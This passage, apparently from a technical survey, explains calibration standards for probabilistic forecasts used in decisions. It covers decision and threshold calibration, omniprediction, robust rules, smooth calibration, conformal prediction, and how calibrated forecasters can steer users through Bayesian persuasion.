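Stays are always above the forecast median in group A and always below it in group B, so half of all stays are below the median, as they should be. The other percentiles are also right overall. Yet the hospital reserves places for the wrong group. It expects to be wrong about 40% of its patients but is wrong about 80%.

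Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, propose a condition that rules this out. For every cutoff and every probability level, *threshold calibration* requires the forecast percentiles to be right among the cases where the forecast chance of exceeding the cutoff is above that level. The hospital's forecasts fail because the patients with a forecast chance above 0.5 are all in group B, and none of them stays longer than the forecast median. If users' losses depend only on whether the outcome exceeds a cutoff, threshold calibration is exactly what they need to predict their average losses.

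Other users care how large the amount is. A farmer who needs c tonnes of hay and harvests y has to buy the shortfall, c − min(y, c). This loss is linear in min(y, c), a *feature* of the outcome, though not in y itself. A forecaster who predicts the average of min(y, c) for every farmer's c can serve them all. Tang and colleagues study losses that are linear in m such features, where m may be very large or infinite.

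They prove that an audit of decision calibration then needs on the order of √m cases, even if users have only two actions. Like the proof for full calibration, this one compares two scenarios that look the same until a forecast repeats. In both, there are m equally common forecasts, and each outcome differs from its forecast by a fixed amount in one of two opposite directions. In the first scenario, the direction is random each time, so the forecasts are right on average. In the second, each forecast has its own permanent direction, and some two-action user acts on exactly the forecasts that err one way. If m is one million, the first repeat takes about 1,250 cases on average.

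This bound matters little for ten diagnoses, since the square root of 10 is about 3. But the farmers' needs can be any number of tonnes, so m is infinite and no sample is large enough.

#### Users who respond smoothly

Tang and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the users. In the *quantal response* model, which economists use to describe imperfect decision-makers, a user takes action a with a probability proportional to exp(−β × expected loss of a). The larger β is, the more closely the user follows the best response. Suppose we divide the gardener's losses by 10, so that they lie between 0 and 1. Covering her beds then costs 0.2, and leaving them open costs p on average. The table shows how often she covers them:

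| Forecast of frost | β = 10 | β = 100 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 48% | 27% | Never |
| 0.21 | 52% | 73% | Always |
| 0.30 | 73% | Nearly always | Always |

The user in the lower-bound proof has to react to differences in expected loss of order 1/√m, which is about a thousandth when m is a million. A user who responds smoothly barely changes their choices over such small differences, so the hidden errors can't correlate with those choices, and the number of cases needed for an audit doesn't depend on m.

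The amount of data needed does depend on β. The bound grows like K²β⁴/ε², so making users ten times sharper multiplies it by 10,000. Blunter users need less data but make more mistakes. Tang and colleagues bound the extra regret from these mistakes by (ln K + 1)/β, which is 0.017 for two actions and β = 100, or 0.17 a night in the gardener's original units. Her actual loss from responding smoothly is at most 0.03 a night, well below that bound.

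Nobody could read a forecast of infinitely many features, so the system instead takes a user's loss function and returns an estimated loss for each action. It calculates the losses the action would have led to under outcomes already observed, then adds them up with weights that depend on the new case. A farmer can use the system without knowing what the features are, but has to enter how much hay the farm needs.

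### The price of an omnipredictor

Training a model for a single loss with a tolerance of ε takes about d/ε² cases, where d measures how complicated the benchmark class is. For a finite class, d is roughly the logarithm of the number of rules, so d is about 7 for 1,000 rules. The 2023 method based on calibrated multiaccuracy needed far more cases. In *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) showed how to serve a very broad class of losses with almost as few cases as a single loss requires. The table uses the formulas that Noarov and Roth (2026) give for the two methods in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, with d = 10 and constants left out.

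| Tolerance | 2023 method: d/ε⁴ + ln(1/ε)/ε¹⁰ | 2025 method: d/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 3 × 10¹³ | 4,000 |
| 0.01 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 100,000 |

Part of the saving comes from replacing calibration with a weaker condition that Okoroafor and colleagues call *proper calibration*. In effect, the forecasts must be right on average both above and below every threshold, but not at each value. Every user's loss is a combination of losses that each have a single threshold, so proper calibration is enough for decision OI, the condition that users can work out the average loss of their best responses.

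The weaker condition needs less data because chance errors cancel. In the earlier example of 10,000 forecasts spread over 100 values, chance alone produced an ECE of about 0.04 for forecasts near one half. Above a given threshold, positive and negative errors are equally common, so together they typically contribute less than 0.004.

The other part of the saving comes from enforcing proper calibration and multiaccuracy together. The algorithm keeps a weight for each condition and increases it when the forecasts violate that condition. For each new case, it finds two neighbouring forecasts at which the weighted sum of the conditions has opposite signs, and chooses between them at random so that the expected error is close to zero whatever the outcome.

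Keeping a weight for every benchmark rule would be impractical for a large class, so Okoroafor and colleagues also give a version that relies on a solver for ordinary training problems. For the losses used in linear and logistic regression, the solver needs to handle only the benchmark rules. For losses that change gradually, it must handle yes/no rules made by applying evenly spaced cutoffs to the benchmark rules' outputs. For all bounded proper losses, it must handle cutoffs at any value.

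### Forecasts that depend on a coin flip

Okoroafor and colleagues' method goes through the sample case by case and produces a slightly different predictor each time. The finished model picks one of these at random for each forecast. Two identical patients may therefore get different probabilities, and an auditor who repeats a query may get a different answer.

Noarov and Roth show that a randomised forecaster can lose her calibration if she tries to remove the randomness by flipping the coins once and keeping the results. Suppose half of all forecasts are for a garden in a hollow, where frost comes every night, and half are for a garden on a hill, where it never comes. For the hollow, she forecasts 2/3 two times out of three and 1/3 otherwise. For the hill, she does the reverse. One third of her forecasts of 1/3 are for the hollow, so frost follows them a third of the time. Frost likewise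 follows her forecasts of 2/3 two thirds of the time, so she is perfectly calibrated. But if she fixes one of these forecasts for each garden, her ECE is 1/6 if both gardens get the same forecast, and higher if they get different ones.

In this example she could learn that the right forecasts are 1 and 0, because each garden comes up so often. Fixing the coins also does no harm when every case is rare, because the luck averages out over many cases. The difficulty is with types of intermediate frequency. For multicalibration with a tolerance of 0.1, the best randomised methods need about 1,000 cases, ignoring constants and logarithms. Estimating the frequency for one type of patient to within 0.1 takes about 100 patients of that type, or 10% of that sample. Fixing the coins is safe only for types that make up less than about 0.1% of the population.

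Noarov and Roth calculate a confidence interval for how often the outcome occurs within each type. The interval is narrow for common types and runs from 0 to 1 for types that don't appear in the data. They then train a randomised predictor whose forecasts must stay in or near these intervals. The more common a type is, the less its forecast can vary, so fixing the predictor's random choices afterwards changes little.

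Deterministic multicalibrated predictors can now be learned from about 1/ε³ cases instead of 1/ε⁶, where ε is the tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 1,000 cases instead of a million. Deterministic omnipredictors now need no more data than randomised ones, apart from logarithmic factors. Gibbs and Tibshirani had already achieved this for proper losses, but their method doesn't extend to other losses.

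### Groups, amounts and several outcomes

The same technique works for any finite list of tests that compare real outcomes with simulated ones. The number of cases needed grows like the logarithm of the number of tests, divided by ε², so going from a thousand tests to a million only doubles the number of cases. Adding tests for particular groups of patients therefore takes relatively few extra cases. Balakrishnan and colleagues use the term *panprediction* for omniprediction that also holds within groups, and Noarov and Roth show that deterministic panpredictors can match the randomised ones too.

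However, such tests usually measure a group's error as a share of the whole population. If a group contains 2% of patients, an average error of 0.01 in the population can mean an error of 0.5 within the group. A clinic that treats only these patients would need a tolerance about fifty times smaller, and so about 2,500 times as much data.

For numerical outcomes, the forecaster has to decide which statistics of the distribution to predict. The original method divides the outcome's range into narrow intervals, about 100 of them for a tolerance of 0.01. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2024) shows that for convex losses that change gradually, users need a number of statistics of order 1/ε^(2/3), where ε is the tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 22, ignoring constants and logarithms.

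A narrower benchmark class can also make training faster. In a *single-index model*, the probability of an event depends on one weighted sum of the features, passed through a rising curve. Logistic regression is the best-known example. *Omnipredicting Single-Index Models with Multi-Index Models* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2024) gives a method for training a predictor that does about as well as the best weighted sum, for every curve that doesn't rise too steeply. The method needs about 1/ε⁴ cases, or 1/ε² if the curve is also never too flat, and runs in time nearly proportional to the size of the data.

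When an event has many possible outcomes, guarantees for a finite list of losses still hold, but the data needed to serve broad classes of losses often grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

### Why no online forecaster can serve every threshold

The sample sizes above assume that all cases come from one stable population. In the round-by-round setting, an adversary picks the cases and the outcomes. Without features, a forecaster in this setting can keep every user's regret to order √T over T rounds, for all bounded proper losses at once. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, prove that this is impossible with features, however much data the forecaster has, even when the benchmark class contains only two rules.

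Both rules are very simple. Each night has a single feature x. Rule A gives x as its forecast, and rule B gives x + 0.25. The adversary starts with an interval, shows its midpoint as the first x, and flips a fair coin to decide whether frost comes. After a frost, the adversary keeps the lower half of the interval, and after a clear night the upper half. The next x is the midpoint of the half that is left. Here is how the first four nights might go, starting with the interval from 0.34 to 0.42:

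| Night | Rule A | Rule B | Outcome | Interval left for x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.63 | Frost | 0.34 to 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.61 | Clear | 0.36 to 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.62 | Clear | 0.37 to 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.625 | Frost | 0.37 to 0.375 |

A user with a threshold of 0.372 who followed rule A would have protected her plants before both frosts and on neither clear night. A user with a threshold of 0.622 would have done equally well with rule B. The halving leaves a pair of thresholds with this property for any sequence of coin flips, because every frost night's x ends up above the remaining interval and every clear night's x ends up below it.

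The forecaster can't do this well for both users. If she gives 0.5 or more, the user with the lower threshold protects, which is a waste if no frost comes. If she gives less, the user with the higher threshold doesn't protect, which is a mistake if frost comes. Suppose a user with threshold v loses v for needless protection and 1 − v for an unprotected frost. Then, whatever the forecast, there is an even chance that one of the two loses about a third. Together they lose at least about T/6 over T nights, while they would have lost nothing by following their rules. At least one of them therefore has a regret of about T/12, which is 833 over 10,000 nights, and the regret per night doesn't shrink as the number of nights grows. If there had been only one rule, the forecaster could have copied it and neither user would have had any regret.

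The proof depends on losses that jump at a threshold. Nights with x = 0.370 and x = 0.375 look almost the same to the forecaster, but someone with a threshold of 0.372 should take opposite actions on them. Since the forecaster must serve every possible threshold, the adversary can choose one after seeing all the coin flips.

### Losses without jumps

As a combination of single-threshold losses, the gardener's loss has all its weight at 0.2, while the squared error has its weight spread evenly from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues show that a forecaster can serve every loss whose weight is spread out in this way. The condition they use is *mixability*. A loss ℓ is β-mixable if any random mixture of forecasts P can be replaced by one forecast p such that

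exp(−β·ℓ(p, y)) ≥ the average of exp(−β·ℓ(P, y))

for both outcomes y. For the proper losses in question, this means that the density of the weight at threshold v is at most 1/(β·v(1 − v)). The squared error has a density of 2 everywhere, so it is 2-mixable. The gardener's loss isn't mixable for any β, because its density at 0.2 is infinite.

Halving an interval does little harm under a mixable loss, because the interval left after each halving carries less of the weight. Liu and colleagues' forecaster keeps a score for every pair of a benchmark rule and a threshold, and chooses a forecast that balances the pulls from all the pairs. Its regret is of order T^(1/3)/β, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the size of the benchmark class.

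They also prove that this rate is the best possible. Over a million nights, an adversary can use 100 stretches of 10,000 nights, each with its own probability of frost. One rule forecasts slightly more than that probability and the other slightly less. In each stretch, the frequency of frost differs from its probability by about 0.005 by chance, which favours one of the rules. A loss chosen afterwards can put its weight on the thresholds from the stretches where chance favoured the same rule, and each of these adds a roughly constant amount to the regret. More stretches wouldn't help the adversary, because each would be shorter, chance would shift its frequency of frost further, and the ranges of thresholds would start to overlap.

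The table compares the rates for a small benchmark class, leaving out logarithms and all constants except the 1/12.

| Losses that one forecaster must serve | Total regret | Over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A short list of mixable proper losses | Constant | 1 |
| All mixable proper losses (fixed β) | T^(1/3) | 100 |
| All losses that change gradually, or a short list of bounded losses | √T | 1,000 |
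| All bounded proper losses | At least T/12 | 83,000 |

A single algorithm by Liu and colleagues achieves the first three rates together, if the forecaster supplies the short lists in advance.

### Who has a jump?

Anyone who chooses from a finite list of actions has a loss that jumps, unless one action is always best. Examples are the gardener, the doctor deciding on a biopsy, the clinic choosing between ruling out melanoma, diagnosing it and referring the patient, and someone who accepts a language model's answer only above a stated confidence. Users who adjust an amount, such as an investor who stakes more as the probability rises, have a loss without jumps. The total loss of a large public, which a weather service might care about, also has no jumps if people's thresholds are well spread out, even though each person's own loss does.

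So the impossibility covers most of the users that decision calibration was designed for, but the adversary needs features and thresholds of unlimited precision. If a computer stores x in the usual 64-bit format, the halving has to stop after about 50 nights. When the benchmark rules can take only a finite number of values, Okoroafor and colleagues' method again serves all bounded proper losses, with regret that grows like √T and only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of values. For two rules rounded to six decimal places, the bound over a million nights is about 0.004 a night, ignoring constants. Most users would lose little by rounding their rules, although Liu and colleagues call this restriction unnatural.

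A forecaster can also list the likely thresholds. If everyone's cost ratio is a multiple of 0.01, the forecaster has only about a hundred two-action losses to serve, and the √T rate applies to them without rounding the rules.

Users can instead blur their own thresholds. If the gardener draws a threshold at random between 0.15 and 0.25 every evening, the weight of her loss is spread over that range and the loss becomes mixable. Blurring adds at most about 0.06 a night to her loss when the forecasts are correct. The guarantee then compares her with someone who follows a benchmark rule and blurs the threshold in the same way, so it no longer covers her against a rule that does well only because of the third decimal place of its output.

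## What a user should do with a partly calibrated forecast

Except for users who blur their thresholds, the standards so far assume that people take the action that would be best if the forecast were correct. Full calibration justifies this, but a forecaster with many outcomes or little data can usually guarantee only partial calibration. A user who knows that guarantee but nothing else about the errors may have reason to act on something other than the stated probability.

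### Preparing for the worst case that the promise allows

Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, work out what a cautious user should do. They define a calibration guarantee by a list of test functions. For each function h on the list, the average of h(forecast) × (outcome − forecast) must be zero. For example, if h is 1 for forecasts below one half and 0 for all others, the average forecast below one half must equal the average outcome in those cases. Full calibration requires the condition to hold for every possible function.

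The user considers every relationship between forecasts and true frequencies that the forecaster's promise allows. For each decision rule, she works out her average loss in the worst of these cases, then picks the rule with the lowest worst-case loss. Full calibration allows only one case, in which the true frequencies match the forecasts, so she takes the action with the lowest expected loss according to the forecast. If the forecaster promises nothing, she ignores the forecasts and takes the action whose worst outcome is least bad, which for the gardener means covering her beds every night.

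Between these extremes, the robust action can differ from the best response. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.05 chance of frost on 100 nights and 0.25 on another 100, and promises only that forecasts below one half are right on average. The gardener can expect 30 frosts, but she doesn't know how many will fall in each group of nights. The table shows her total loss over the 200 nights.

| Rule | Loss if both forecasts are right | Loss in the worst case |
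|---|---|---|
| Cover at 0.25 only (best response) | 250 | 500 |
| Cover at 0.05 only | 450 | 500 |
| Always cover | 400 | 400 |
| Never cover | 300 | 300 |

The best response does worst if all 30 frosts come on the nights with a forecast of 0.05. The robust rule is never to cover, which costs her 300 whichever nights have frost. This is the best response to the average forecast, 0.15, which is below her threshold of 0.2. Kiyani and colleagues prove that when the forecaster sorts forecasts into bins and promises only that each bin is right on average, the robust rule is to best respond to the average forecast in the bin. The user can calculate that average from past forecasts without seeing any outcomes.

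The proof reverses the order of play. In the original problem, the user picks a rule and an adversary then picks the worst frequencies. Because the user's average loss is linear in the frequencies, a minimax theorem guarantees the same result if the adversary goes first and the user sees the frequencies before choosing. The adversary therefore picks the frequencies that maximize the loss of a user who knows them, and the robust rule is the best response to those frequencies. At a frequency of p, the gardener loses the smaller of 2 and 10p. Her average loss per night is 1.25 with frequencies of 0.05 and 0.25, and only 1 with frequencies of 0.3 and 0. It reaches 1.5, the most that the promise allows, when the frequency is 0.15 on both kinds of night, because the forecasts then don't help her decide which nights to protect.

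For other promises, duality attaches a price λᵢ to each test function hᵢ. At a forecast of v, the adversary chooses the frequency p that maximises

L(p) − p·(λ₁h₁(v) + … + λ_k h_k(v)),

where L(p) is the loss of the best action at frequency p. A computer can find the k prices once and then solve this small problem for each new forecast.

### When the best response is also the robust rule

Suppose the forecaster promises to be right on average over the forecasts above 0.2, and also over those below. This is decision calibration for the gardener's decision, and Kiyani and colleagues prove that the robust rule is then, once again, to best respond to the forecast.

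To see why, suppose the forecast is 0.22 on 50 nights and 0.28 on another 50. Under the promise, all 25 expected frosts could come on the 0.22 nights, but she covers her beds on all 100 nights, so her loss doesn't depend on which nights have frost. Leaving the beds open at 0.22 would help only if frost were rare on those nights. But the frost frequency could also be 0.25 at both forecasts, and then leaving them open would increase her loss. Acting on the average forecast wouldn't change her decisions either, just as averaging didn't change the doctor's.

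This extends a result by Zhao and colleagues, who compared the best response only with rules that are best for some other user. That left out the doctor who orders a biopsy when the forecast is between 0.2 and 0.4 but not when it is higher. Kiyani and colleagues' result covers her rule and every other rule based on the forecast, though in a weaker sense. Her rule may still do better than the best response, but she can't count on that if the guarantee is all she knows. If she also has records of past outcomes, she might find a better rule in them.

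Further promises never change the conclusion, so one forecaster can satisfy many users at once. For example, a provider whose forecasts are right on average within each bin of width 0.1 gives the gardener and the vineyard owner all they need, because their thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6 lie on the edges of bins. The nursery owner's threshold of 0.05 lies inside a bin, so if he is cautious, he should treat all forecasts between 0 and 0.1 alike.

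If each average may be off by ε, the best response's worst-case loss is within order m·L·ε of the lowest achievable, where m is the number of actions and L measures how strongly the user's loss depends on the outcome. For the gardener, m is 2 and L is 10, so an ε of 0.01 gives a gap of at most 0.2 a night, up to a constant factor.

### What caution cost in two experiments

Ordinary training can give a guarantee of this kind without extra work. If a neural network has a linear last layer and training has minimised its squared error, the average product of its forecast and its error is zero. Kiyani and colleagues derived the robust rule for this guarantee and tested it on two datasets. In one, a bicycle-hire planner chose among three staffing levels using a forecast of the number of riders that day. In the other, an investor chose among three levels of investment using a forecast of local house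 values.

| User and rule | Ordinary test data | Worst case for the best response | Worst case for the robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, best response | 0.474 | 0.393 | 0.402 |
| Planner, robust rule | 0.463 | 0.412 | 0.410 |
| Investor, best response | 0.216 | 0.155 | 0.160 |
| Investor, robust rule | 0.207 | 0.166 | 0.164 |

The researchers constructed the worst cases by altering the test outcomes in ways the promise allows. Compared with the best response, the robust rule lowered the planner's payoff by 2% and the investor's by 4% on ordinary data, and raised them by 5% and 7% in the best response's worst case. If these were the only two possibilities, the worst case would need a probability of at least 37% for the planner and 45% for the investor for the robust rule to do better on average. The investor's problem is also simpler than it looks, because the largest investment is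 never the best choice at the costs the paper gives.

Given these figures, a user whose new cases resemble the old ones has little reason for caution. The robust rule suits users who expect conditions to change but can't tell how.

### Small shifts across a threshold

A forecaster who doesn't know users' thresholds may aim for smooth calibration instead, which lets errors at neighbouring forecasts offset one another. This can lead a user with a sharp threshold to make bad decisions. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. A forecast of 50% every day would be perfectly calibrated, and these forecasts are within 0.0001 of it, so the smooth calibration error is tiny. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the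 forecast is above 50% is wrong every day.

Hartline and colleagues propose adding random noise to each forecast before acting on it. Suppose the noise is equally likely to take any value between −0.01 and 0.01. The user then takes an umbrella on 50.5% of the dry days and 49.5% of the wet ones. She is wrong about half the time, as she would be with a forecast of 50% every day. The noise makes the two forecasts nearly interchangeable to her, so a tiny error can no longer control what she does. (People who already respond gradually, as in the quantal response model, need no extra noise.)

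Noise also makes the gardener sometimes act wrongly when the forecast is close to 0.2. If the forecasts are correct, noise of this size adds up to 0.0125 a night to her losses. If the forecasts are ε away from perfect calibration on average, noise of size σ leads to a total harm of order σ + ε/σ, which is smallest when σ is about √ε. Hartline and colleagues prove that both the ECE and the CDL of the noisy forecasts are then of order √ε, so an error of 0.0001 in the original forecasts becomes a harm of about 0.01 for users.

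They also prove that no other way of adjusting the forecasts afterwards, without seeing the outcomes, can guarantee a better rate than √ε, even for one particular user. A forecaster who cares about decisions therefore does better to use a method designed for them. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the best known method for staying close to calibration gives a CDL of about 0.03 after noise is added to its forecasts, and no method of this kind could get below 0.01. Hu and Wu's method, which is designed for decisions, reaches 0.001.

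The umbrella example is extreme because the frequency of rain jumps from 1 to 0 between two almost identical forecasts. Hartline and colleagues note that if the forecaster's bias changes gradually with the forecast, the ECE is of order √ε even without noise. Whether a real model's forecasts need the noise therefore depends on how abruptly the model's bias changes with the forecast.

*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) extends calibration's no-regrets guarantee to users who add noise to the forecasts. If the smooth calibration error is ε and the noise has scale σ, remapping the noisy forecasts can lower the average loss of any user with a bounded loss by at most order σ + ε/σ. A forecaster can estimate ε from a sample and then tell users how much noise to add.

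The remapping has to use the noisy forecasts too. In the umbrella example, someone who reverses the exact forecasts, taking an umbrella only when they are below 50%, is right every day. A user who adds noise is wrong half the time, so no guarantee could hold for her if the remapping used the exact forecasts.

Gopalan and colleagues also tighten the bound on how much more a user can lose than she would with another predictor. When the other predictor is perfectly calibrated, Hartline and colleagues' bound, restated for this comparison, is about σ + d/σ, where d is the distance between the two predictors. If d is 0.05 and the noise σ is 0.01, that is about 5, which is too large to be informative when losses lie between −1 and 1. The new bound is σ + ε/σ + d, or about 0.07 if ε is 0.0001, ignoring constants. It doesn't require noise in the other predictor's forecasts. The comparison can also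 include predictors that aren't calibrated, but only with noise added to their forecasts, and d is again divided by σ.

### A list of outcomes in place of probabilities

*Conformal prediction* replaces the probabilities with a list of outcomes, such as "mole or wart", that contains the true outcome in at least, say, 90% of cases. To build such lists, a provider can take 99 cases with known outcomes that were not used in training. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. The 90th smallest score becomes the cutoff, and a new patient's list contains every diagnosis whose score is at or below it. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 cases, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores, so her list contains that diagnosis at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds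 even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) ask which users such a list suits. They consider people who want a limit that their loss will exceed in at most a share α of cases, and who want that limit as low as possible on average. In finance, such a limit is called *value at risk*. If the list is all these users have, their best rule is to take the action whose worst loss over the list is lowest. If the list is "mole or wart", the doctor orders no biopsy and her limit is 0, but if it includes melanoma, she orders one and her limit is 2.

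These users lose nothing by receiving a well-designed list of outcomes instead of full probabilities. *Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) independently proves a parallel result for statistical estimates, and both proofs use the same idea. They start with any rule that chooses an action for each patient and gives a limit on the loss, where the limits hold 90% of the time. For each patient, the list contains the outcomes under which the chosen action would stay within its limit. The list therefore contains the true outcome exactly when the limit holds, which is 90% of the time. Choosing the action with the lowest worst-case loss over that list then gives a limit at least as low as the original.

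However, the best list depends on the user's losses, so the provider has to know those losses to build it. A list built without that knowledge still gives a valid limit, but the limit may be higher than necessary.

The promise is also an average over patients. Suppose two equally large groups have melanoma probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15. The 90% lists that are best for the doctor leave melanoma off for everyone, because that is wrong for only 10% of patients overall. She orders no biopsies, and her limit of 0 fails for 15% of the second group. Kiyani and colleagues note that their theory extends to promises that hold within each group, which would rule out that 15% failure rate.

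Value at risk also doesn't measure how bad the remaining cases are. If the loss from a missed melanoma were 1,000 instead of 10, the lists in this example would be the same, though a doctor who minimised her average loss would order a biopsy for everyone. Andrews and Chen show how a user can still protect her average loss. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and a safe fallback has a loss of C. If she follows a recommendation only when its limit is at most C, and otherwise uses the fallback, her average loss is at most C + α(1 − C). With C = 0.2 and α = 0.05, that is 0.24, even if she doesn't know how the data arose. They use this approach to choose which language model should answer a query. In some cases, a model with a lower estimated payoff has the better guarantee because its estimate is more precise.

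### What other users lose with a list

Most of the users considered so far care about their average loss, and a list doesn't show them which of its outcomes are more likely. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways these users might use a list and finds no single best procedure. Suppose 80% of lesions are moles, 15% are warts and 5% are melanomas, and the doctor receives the list "mole or melanoma" with 90% coverage. If she rescales the base rates to fit the list, she gets a melanoma probability of about 0.05 and orders no biopsy. If she treats the listed outcomes as equally likely, she gets 0.5 and orders one. The correct probability is the share of lesions given this list that are melanomas, which the list doesn't provide.

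Hullman and colleagues also warn that people misread the 90% as applying to the case in front of them. But a short list can save a busy expert from considering a thousand possible labels. Finding out whether people decide better with lists or with stated confidence requires experiments.

Each approach makes its own demands on users:

| Answer and response | What the user wants | What else the approach needs |
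|---|---|---|
| Decision-calibrated forecast, best response | A low average loss | The forecaster has checked the user's decision |
| Weaker promise, robust rule | A low average loss in the worst case allowed | The user knows the exact promise and how often each forecast occurs |
| Smoothly calibrated forecast, noisy response | A low average loss | The user accepts some randomness near the threshold |
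| List of outcomes, worst-case choice | A limit that the loss rarely exceeds | The user sets a failure rate and, for the best lists, reveals their losses |

All four also assume that the user has no relevant information beyond the model's prediction. For a doctor who has also talked to the patient, Hullman and colleagues suggest calibrating forecasts to both the model's prediction and the doctor's own. This requires records of doctors' predictions from before they saw the model's.

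## How a calibrated forecaster can still steer its users

Robust rules and lists of outcomes protect users against a forecaster's errors. But a forecaster may also have a stake in what users do, and may know more than she reveals. Calibration stops her from exaggerating systematically, but it doesn't require her to give different forecasts for cases she can tell apart, so she can withhold information in whatever way suits her.

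### The prosecutor's forecasts

The standard example comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), which founded the study of how an informed person can influence a rational listener by choosing what to reveal. A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge thinks convicting an innocent defendant is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. In the original example, the prosecutor designs an investigation and must report its result, but the numbers are the same if he knows who is guilty and gives the judge a probability.

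Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. If the prosecutor is honest, he gives a probability of guilt of 1 for those 30 and 0 for the rest, and the judge convicts 30. Suppose he instead picks 30 innocent defendants at random, groups them with the guilty ones, and gives 0.5 for all 60 and 0 for the other 40. Half of the 60 are guilty and none of the 40 are, so both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the judge convicts all 60.

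She can know exactly what he is doing and still have no better option, since a defendant with a forecast of 0.5 is as likely to be guilty as not, given everything she has heard. She decides 70 cases correctly, just as she would have done by acquitting everyone without listening to him. (If she needed slightly more than 0.5 to convict, he could group 29 innocent defendants with the guilty ones, give 0.508 and get 59 convictions.)

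Suppose a firm that rents out heaters for 5 a night uses the same trick in the local frost forecast it publishes. Frost comes on 30 of 100 nights and costs each customer 10 if they have no heater. The firm knows in advance which nights will have frost. It forecasts a 0.5 chance of frost on those 30 nights and on 30 clear ones, and 0 on the other 40, so its customers rent heaters on 60 nights instead of 30. The table shows average losses per night for these customers and for the three earlier users, who also stand to lose 10.

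| User | Cost of protection | No forecast | Pooled forecasts | Honest forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Gardener | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Heater customer | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Vineyard | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |

The heater customers, for whom the firm designed the forecasts, get no benefit from them. The gardener does better than with no forecast because she can leave her beds open on 40 nights, but she pays twice as much as she would with honest forecasts.

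A user with a low threshold is easier to steer. If the event happens with frequency b and a user acts at a threshold t above b, the forecaster can use pooling to make the user act in a share b/t of cases. In a mild region where frost comes on 2% of nights, pooling could make the nursery owner, whose threshold is 0.05, close his vents on 40% of nights.

Kamenica and Gentzkow find a forecaster's best forecasts by plotting her payoff against the probability that the listener believes. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from there up. His forecasts must average 0.3, and mixing two forecasts gives him an average payoff on the straight line between their points on the graph. His highest possible average payoff is therefore the height at 0.3 of the *concave closure*, the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below the payoff curve. Here the closure rises in a straight line from 0 at a forecast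 of 0 to 1 at a forecast of 0.5, so its height at 0.3 is 0.6, which is the conviction rate. In general, a forecaster does best to reveal nothing if her payoff curve is concave and everything if it is convex.

### What a calibration test lets through

The prosecutor knows each defendant's guilt for certain, but most forecasters know only probabilities. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, characterise what such a forecaster can get away with when users check her record. They assume that the outcomes follow a stable random pattern, so that long-run frequencies settle down. The calibrated forecasts are then exactly those that she could produce by pooling honest ones. She takes some of the cases with one honest probability and some with another, puts them together, and announces the average. (The technical name for the result is a *mean-preserving contraction*.)

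In one example, each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before, so the honest forecast is an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster can also say 60% and 40% and stay calibrated. She says 60% on a group of days where the honest forecast is 80% for two-thirds of them and 20% for the rest, and she says 40% on a group with those proportions reversed. She can't say 100% and 0%, because she can't put together a group of days on which it always rains or one on which it never does.

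Users in this model don't need to know anything about the weather or the forecaster's methods. In each period they compare her past forecasts with the outcomes. If the average gap is within a margin that shrinks over time, they trust the new forecast. Otherwise they ignore it, and she incurs a fixed penalty. Jain and Perchet prove that, with a large enough penalty, the most she can earn in the long run is exactly what she would earn in Kamenica and Gentzkow's problem. The difficult part of the proof is showing that she can't do better overall by failing the test on purpose, so that users listen to her only on days that suit her. Her gain from doing this is at most proportional to the number of failures, so a large enough penalty outweighs it.

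Jain and Perchet apply this to a financial platform that forecasts whether the market will be in a high or a low state. The honest forecasts are 5% and 95%. Precise forecasts improve the platform's reputation, but users spend more time on it when they are uncertain. If these two motives are suitably balanced, the platform does best by announcing 15% and 85% instead. When the true probability is 5%, it announces 15% eight times out of nine and 85% otherwise. Someone who invests whenever the forecast is above one half is then wrong on 15% of days instead of 5%. The platform still passes the calibration test, even though on some of those days it announced 85% when it knew the probability was 5%.

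#### Users who learn from experience

A user might ignore the stated probabilities and learn from experience which actions work best. Hedge and similar low-regret methods do this by tracking what each action would have earned in past rounds with the same forecast. Jain and Perchet show that a forecaster can always do at least as well against such a user as when it must pass a calibration test, and can sometimes do better.

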